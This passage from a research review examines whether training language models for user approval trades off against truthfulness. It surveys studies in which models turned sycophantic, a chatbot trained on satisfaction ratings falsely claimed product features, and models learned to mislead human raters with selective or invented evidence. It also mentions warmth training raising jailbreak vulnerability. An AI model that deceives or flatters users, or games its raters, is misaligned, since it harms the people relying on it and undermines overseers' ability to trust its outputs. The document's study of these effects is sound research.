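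In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They used an AI classifier to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a user's claim of being persecuted. In all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations overall.

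The researchers also looked for signs that the distortion had happened. The share of positive ratings was still above average in conversations where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average where they seemed to have acted against their own values or judgement. Users in the second group often expressed regret. People can give a low rating once they recognise a bad outcome, but someone who has accepted a false belief may never realise it is false.

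These are correlations. People who seek confirmation may give more positive ratings whatever the reply, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a courteous correction. Users also choose when to leave a rating, so the rated conversations do not represent all conversations. In a separate sample of ordinary use, fewer than one in a thousand conversations had severe potential for distorted beliefs.

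### Whether people notice sycophancy

Batzner and colleagues argue that tests of sycophancy should use a more neutral term, such as "agreeableness bias", because "sycophancy" implies an attempt to win approval. They also criticised these tests for never asking people how they perceive the replies. The experiments on trust and quality address part of this criticism by measuring approval directly, but they do not always measure whether participants recognised the behaviour as sycophantic. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) provides an eight-item questionnaire to measure this, which its developers used with 838 conversations between people and chatbots.

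Training can reward sycophancy even when raters don't notice it, because their ratings count either way. But whether they notice may determine whether sycophancy gains or loses approval, as the experiment on autonomous vehicles suggests. Opinions also vary among people who do notice. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy and found serious concern in about 9% of them and complaints about lost trust in about 1%. Some users welcomed the behaviour as emotional support. People who post about a chatbot's sycophancy are unlikely to be typical users, so these percentages are a poor guide to general opinion.

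### How much a courteous correction loses

The theorems depend on how much less people approve of a courteous, correct answer than an agreeable false one. An ideal experiment would recruit people who hold a false belief, randomly assign them a correction or an agreement of equal warmth and length, and ask them to rate it. None of these studies did all of this, but several came close.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) measured accuracy and approval for four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy above agreement while remaining respectful. Another was told to be mildly sycophantic, a third to be strongly sycophantic, and the fourth had no special instructions. To measure accuracy, they had a simulated user repeatedly challenge the model's answers to factual questions. To measure approval, they had 200 people each discuss three policy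 proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions.

The objective version still answered 81.9% of the factual questions correctly after the challenges, compared with 59.6% for the version without instructions. But people rated the objective version lower, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust on five-point scales. The sycophantic versions' accuracy fell to 44.7% and 8.7%, and people did not rate them detectably higher than the version without instructions. This suggests that a developer could remove the most extreme sycophancy with little loss of approval.

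The lower ratings for the objective version do not quite measure how much approval an AI loses by being truthful, because people rated discussions of policy, which has no correct answer, and the factual questions came from a different task. Naveed and Fain also could not separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of tone.

Isley and colleagues isolated the effect of tone by rewriting replies to Reddit posts to sound more receptive while keeping the verdict that the poster was in the wrong. In a preregistered experiment, 200 people rated the original and rewritten versions on a seven-point scale. Rewriting raised the ratings of human comments by 1.50 points but those of models' replies by only 0.13. The obvious explanation is that the human comments were harsh, while the models' replies were already fairly tactful.

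Rewording a rude correction politely can therefore recover a lot of approval. Comparing agreement with a typical Reddit comment would greatly exaggerate how much approval honesty loses. But better wording would probably recover only a small part of the loss that Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured, since an AI wrote their disapproving replies too. Participants in the rewriting experiment were also judging advice to someone else, and people who are themselves at fault may care about tone differently.

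*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) reports that real users objected more often when an assistant correctly challenged their position (19.3%) than when it mistakenly endorsed it (12.2%). The analysis was exploratory, and an AI judge decided what was correct. When another model labeled 150 challenges, users had objected to 14% of those it labeled correct and 27% of those it labeled incorrect, which suggests that they respond to correctness as well as to disagreement. Users who do not object to an answer may still rate it poorly.

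The next table shows two of these results, and the immediate ratings from the earlier shopping experiment, as fractions of the rating scale's range.

| Less agreeable or more truthful reply | Compared with | Subject | Rating lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproval (Cheng, Lee and colleagues) | Affirmation | Personal conflicts | 8–15% |
| Objective chatbot (Naveed and Fain) | Chatbot without instructions | Policy opinions | 16% |
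| Truthful shopping chatbot | Deceptive shopping chatbot | Product features | 1% |

The two larger losses concern morals and opinions, where the less agreeable reply was not necessarily truer. The small loss concerns facts, but the deceptive chatbot was making false promises, not agreeing with a customer's mistake. When Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers judged responses to factual misconceptions, they usually preferred a correction with an explanation, so the average loss from such corrections may even be negative. However, the crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, and people who did might have chosen differently.

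Always telling the truth can lose approval even if courteous corrections win on average. Suppose agreement earns 0.1 more approval than courteous correction on 30% of prompts, and courteous correction earns 0.2 more on the rest. Correction is then ahead by 0.11 on average. But a policy that maximizes approval would agree on the 30% and correct on the rest, so always correcting earns 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 less than that policy. Averages like those in the table cannot show this loss. Measuring it requires ratings of both replies to each prompt from people who hold the false belief.

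## What happens to accuracy when models are trained to please

Studies of ratings show which replies people prefer, but not how training on those preferences changes a model. To find out, researchers have trained models for satisfaction, for approval of their answers or for warmth, and compared how often the models were wrong before and after. Most of these models became less faithful in some respect. These results don't show that the loss of faithfulness was unavoidable, since another training method might have pleased people just as much without it.

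### What an estimate of the frontier requires

To estimate the frontier between approval and truth, researchers must measure both on the same model and prompts. They also need results at several strengths of training, because two points cannot show the shape of a curve. Finally, they have to search for better policies than the ones their first method produces, because that method's results may be far from the best possible.

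The teacher's case shows how misleading such a curve can be. Suppose the average ratings are 0.8 for agreement, 0.7 for courteous correction and 0.5 for blunt correction. Ordinary RLHF starts from the base model that agrees 30% of the time and uses the original reward scores of 1, 0.5 and −0.5.

| Model | Approval | Truth | Highest truth possible at this approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.670 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
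| RLHF, β = 1 | 0.727 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| RLHF, β = 3 | 0.775 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Always correcting courteously would raise approval from 0.67 to 0.70 and truth from 0.70 to 1. A researcher who saw only the approval and truth scores would wrongly conclude that every gain in approval reduces truth. The trained models come close to the frontier only at β = 3, when they have almost stopped giving blunt corrections.

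Some tests cannot show a tradeoff because they produce only one score. *Beacon*, for example, describes a "structural trade-off" between truthfulness and flattery, but its test has a model choose between a well-reasoned answer and a flattering one for each of 420 prompts. Choosing the flattering answer means rejecting the well-reasoned one, so more flattery means less accuracy by construction. The annotators scored the answers for critical thinking and fluency, not for how much a user would like them.

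One sample prompt asks about the myth that people use only ten percent of their brains. The flattering answer says that some people see the myth as an oversimplification, but that it still highlights the brain's untapped potential. This answer neither clearly endorses the myth nor corrects it. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends measuring agreement, correctness and calibration separately, since a reply can be polite or admit uncertainty without endorsing a false premise.

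### Satisfaction and truth during training

The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues comes closest to a measured tradeoff curve, because they tracked satisfaction and value to customers on the same model throughout training. When a simulated customer rated the chatbot immediately, satisfaction rose steadily while value fell. The same thing happened when they trained Llama 3 to recommend restaurants and to advise students on courses. When the simulated customer rated the shopping chatbot after seeing the outcome, satisfaction and value rose together.

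Training for satisfaction therefore doesn't always reduce truthfulness, even in the same task. But the results don't show whether the highest levels of satisfaction require deception. Training on immediate ratings raised the simulated customer's satisfaction far more than training on hindsight ratings did, and no truthful model in the experiment came close to that level.

In the study with 200 people, the deceptive chatbot's immediate rating was 0.05 points higher than the truthful one's. Each group had about 100 participants and individual ratings varied widely, so this difference could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with the truthful chatbot being rated anywhere from about 0.3 points lower to about 0.2 points higher. People who used the truthful chatbot tended to give higher immediate ratings when they got more value from their decision. The researchers found no such relationship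 for the deceptive chatbot.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined what the models trained on immediate ratings had learned. They varied what the chatbot knew about the cheapest of the three products, then recorded how often it claimed this product had the feature the customer wanted. The table shows the results for Llama 3.

| What the chatbot knew | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
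|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, more than 80% of replies received the top satisfaction rating, up 48% from the original model. The chatbot still distinguished between the three situations, but much less than before.

The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs by asking it a multiple-choice question about the product and recording the probability it gave each answer. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 minus the strength of the correlation between these beliefs and the model's claims. It is 0 if claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 if they are unrelated. Training raised the index by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it. In this case, training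 for satisfaction reduced faithfulness to the model's own beliefs as well as to the facts.

Training also made the chatbot more likely to mislead customers with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Before training, such replies were associated with a 0.49 drop in value to the customer. After training, the drop was 0.89, larger than the drop for claims without evidence. A test that counted only false sentences would therefore underestimate how much customers lost.

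*Machine Bullshit* compares each model only before and after training, which gives two data points per model, too few to trace a tradeoff curve. The models also learned from simulated customers, who were easier to deceive than the people in the shopping study.

### Raters who accept more wrong answers

In an earlier experiment, human raters tried to judge correctness. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. For each question, the first model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer, with the story in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

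Approval here means the share of outputs that raters judged correct. The researchers trained one version of the question-answering model with a reward model based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, and another with a reward model made for the task.

| Task and reward | Change in approval |
|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points |
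| Programming | +14.3 points |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases, but the models misled raters more often. With the task-specific reward model, raters accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. For programs, the share of wrong outputs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points. The question-answering model learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and the programming model wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests raters tried.

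In these results, approval rose while accuracy stayed about the same. This shows that approval can become a worse guide to accuracy, as Lang and colleagues' theory predicts when raters see only part of the evidence, but it does not show that models lost accuracy in exchange for approval.

Later work casts doubt on how realistic the training was. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report what they consider major bugs in the code. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the program cut them to 482 before the model received them, so the model usually had no way to find the answer. The reward model received none of the story, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded convincing.

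Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, this time supplying the full text. They also used a newer model and told it to reason before answering. Reward and accuracy then rose together. They corrected only one of the three experiments and did not collect new human ratings, so they have not shown that people would be misled less often. Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate raters without time to check a long text.

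Both positions fit the same explanation. If neither the model nor the reward model has the information needed to recognise a correct answer, training can only make answers sound more convincing. If both have it, answering correctly may be the easiest way to earn a higher reward.

### Training for warmth

Developers can also try to please users by changing a model's tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to sound warmer. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 ChatGPT replies from real conversations with more empathy, informality and validation but the same meaning and factual content. They then trained the models to imitate the rewritten replies, without using ratings or preferences.

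The researchers compared each original model with its warm version on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%. The warm versions' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, with increases ranging from 4.9 points for general knowledge to 8.6 for medicine. The abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, which are larger than these averages.

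What users wrote also mattered:

| Addition to the question | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4 points |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| Deference towards the model | 5.2 points |
| A false belief | 11 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations for the errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

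The most informative control was to train three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease, so further training alone does not make a model less accurate. Telling models to be warm, without training them, also increased errors, but less consistently.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a reply is sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, the reply shifts towards it and the shift makes the reply less sound. By this definition, many of the warm models' extra errors were not sycophancy, because the models made them even when the user had expressed no belief. The paper also argues that being agreeable and being truthful often go together, and conflict only when keeping a good rapport would mean leaving a mistake uncorrected.

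Warmth is also not the same as approval. People confirmed that the new replies sounded warmer, but the researchers did not ask how satisfied users were. In the experiments on affirmation by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, a warmer style had no detectable effect on ratings of quality. The loss of accuracy therefore cannot be expressed as errors per point of approval.

The method used to create the training data suggests that better policies exist. A developer could let the original model answer each question and then have a second model rewrite the answer more warmly without changing its content. If the rewriting worked as intended, the answers would be warmer than the original model's and equally accurate. The researchers checked 50 of their rewritten replies against the originals but did not test this two-step procedure on the factual questions. They say that other ways of making models warm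 might not have the same effect, and suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement.

Warmth training also makes models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety rules. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, tried a similar approach to this problem. They reduced the vulnerability in experiments on four models by making the users in the training conversations disagreeable and pairing them with warm, calming replies. Training data made up only of friendly exchanges may lack examples of warmth combined with resistance, so part of the harm may come from the choice of examples. However, the experiments concerned safety, and the remedy might not restore accuracy.

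### When preference training changes what a source says

Preference training can also reduce faithfulness to a source text. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that differ only in their central claim. One document in each pair contains a claim that models accept and the other a conflicting claim, and each presents its claim as the conclusion of a large study. The model's task is to summarise the document, whether or not the claim is true. A summary that reports the claim and adds a separate disclaimer still counts as faithful.

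The researchers calculate a faithfulness gap by subtracting the share of faithful summaries for conflicting documents from the share for documents the model agrees with. They measured it in successive versions of the same models, before and after direct preference optimisation:

| Model | Gap before preference training | Gap after preference training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 points | 11.3 points |
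| Tülu 3 8B | 6.3 points | 26.1 points |
| Tülu 3 70B | 4.2 points | 31.2 points |

The type of error changed too. When summarizing documents about safety topics, such as health misinformation, the largest model reversed the source's claim without indicating it in 6% of summaries before preference training and 47% afterwards.

This behaviour is almost the reverse of sycophancy. If a model reads an article endorsing the ten-percent myth and reports that the article rejects it, the model is right about the brain but misreports the article. Training can therefore make a model less faithful to its source while making its statements about the world more accurate, and a single "faithfulness" score would hide the difference.

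The researchers did not measure whether people preferred the unfaithful summaries. They did score summaries with the Tülu 3 reward model, which rated the faithful one higher in 97% of pairs on matters of opinion and 79% on safety topics. A second way of pairing the summaries gave conflicting results. The simple explanation for misreporting, that the reward favours it, seems to be wrong, although the reward favours accuracy least on the topics where models misreport most.

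Zahraei and colleagues also varied the training data, using their own versions of an 8-billion-parameter model. Removing the safety examples reduced the gap after preference training by only 1.6 points, from 21.8 to 20.2. On safety topics alone, the share of faithful summaries rose by 7.5 points, but the model's average score on safety tests fell from 80 to 48.

The researchers got better results from a more targeted change. They rebuilt the preference pairs so that the chosen replies were faithful summaries of conflicting documents, then repeated the preference training. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points, so about half of the gap depended on which examples the pairs marked as better, not on preference training itself. Instructing models to report the source faithfully was less reliable. It helped most of them but made five of the fifteen worse, partly because it discouraged honest disclaimers.

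### Comparisons across models

An easier approach is to test many existing models and see whether the more useful ones are also more truthful. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *BrokenMath*, did this with 501 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions. They altered each problem so that it asked for a proof of a false statement, and counted a reply as sycophantic if the model produced a "proof" without noticing the error. They also measured what they call utility, the share of the original problems that a model solved.

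Sycophancy ranged from 28.5% for GPT-5 to 70.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1 among the 11 models, most of which newer models have since replaced. The correlation between utility and sycophancy was −0.68, so models that solved more problems tended to accept fewer false statements. DeepSeek-V3.1 weakened this correlation considerably because it solved almost half of the problems but was the most sycophantic. Without it, the correlation is −0.88.

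Utility here means mathematical ability, and nobody asked users which replies they preferred, so the result does not show that approval and truth go together. Ability probably explains much of the correlation. On proof problems, GPT-5 accepted the false version of 21% of the problems it could solve and 47% of those it could not.

Even a correlation between real approval and truth could not show whether a tradeoff exists. Suppose three models can each reach any combination of approval and truth scores that adds up to no more than a fixed total, which is 1.0 for the weakest model, 1.2 for the next and 1.4 for the strongest. If every developer splits the total evenly, the models score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on both measures. Approval and truth are then perfectly correlated across the models, although each model faces a strict tradeoff between them.

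A negative correlation between approval and truth also doesn't prove that a tradeoff is unavoidable. Three models might have approval scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and truth scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, respectively. These scores are perfectly negatively correlated, but a better training method might bring all three models to 0.9 on both. Correlations are similarly ambiguous in image restoration, where accuracy and realism rise together among poor algorithms but move in opposite directions among the best.

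Tests also give conflicting trends as models become stronger or larger. In *BrokenMath*, stronger models tended to be less sycophantic. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, larger models tended to misreport sources more. For Llama 3.1, the gap grew from 7 points at 8 billion parameters to 26 at 70 billion. *EvalSafetyGap* attributes such disagreements partly to differences in model families, preference data and test design.

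Changing one model is more informative than comparing several. When Petrov and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.1 to check whether a problem was correct before solving it, sycophancy fell by 34 percentage points, to about 36%, so the model had been far from its own limit. Training a small Qwen model on examples of good behaviour lowered sycophancy from 55.5% to 50.9% and raised the share of original problems it solved from 33.6% to 37.9%. Each of these scores has a margin of error of more than 4 points, and neither measures approval.

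### What researchers have and have not measured

The experiments use different units, and two of the six have no measure of approval:

| Experiment | Measure of approval | Measure of faithfulness | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping chatbot (Liang and colleagues) | Satisfaction, from −1 to 1 | Value to the customer, from −1 to 1 | Amount of training, timing of ratings |
| *Machine Bullshit* | Share of top ratings | Share of false claims | Before and after training |
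| Wen and colleagues | Share of outputs judged correct | Share of correct outputs | Before and after training |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | None (warmth instead) | Error rate | Original, warm and cold versions |
| Zahraei and colleagues | None | Share of faithful summaries | Training stage, training data |
| Naveed and Fain | Ratings on five-point scales | Accuracy after challenges | Four sets of instructions |

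The shopping experiment has the most complete design, but the value of a purchase is only an indirect measure of truth because it also depends on price. The training curves come from simulated customers, and the study with people compared only two finished models. Naveed and Fain compared four versions of one model that differed in their instructions rather than their training, and measured approval and accuracy on different tasks.

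Approval and truth improved together in some cases. Satisfaction and value both rose when simulated customers rated the chatbot after seeing the outcome, and reward and accuracy both rose in Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment. Training for approval therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy. A tradeoff frontier could still exist, because a model that starts well inside it can improve on both measures before reaching it.

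None of these experiments estimates how much approval a model must lose to stop endorsing users' false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues varied optimisation strength through best-of-N, but scored the replies with reward models instead of asking people. Researchers could combine the existing methods by training one model with penalties of different sizes for false agreement and having people who hold the false beliefs rate its replies. The ratings would also need to cover the most appealing corrections the researchers can write, not only those the model produces.
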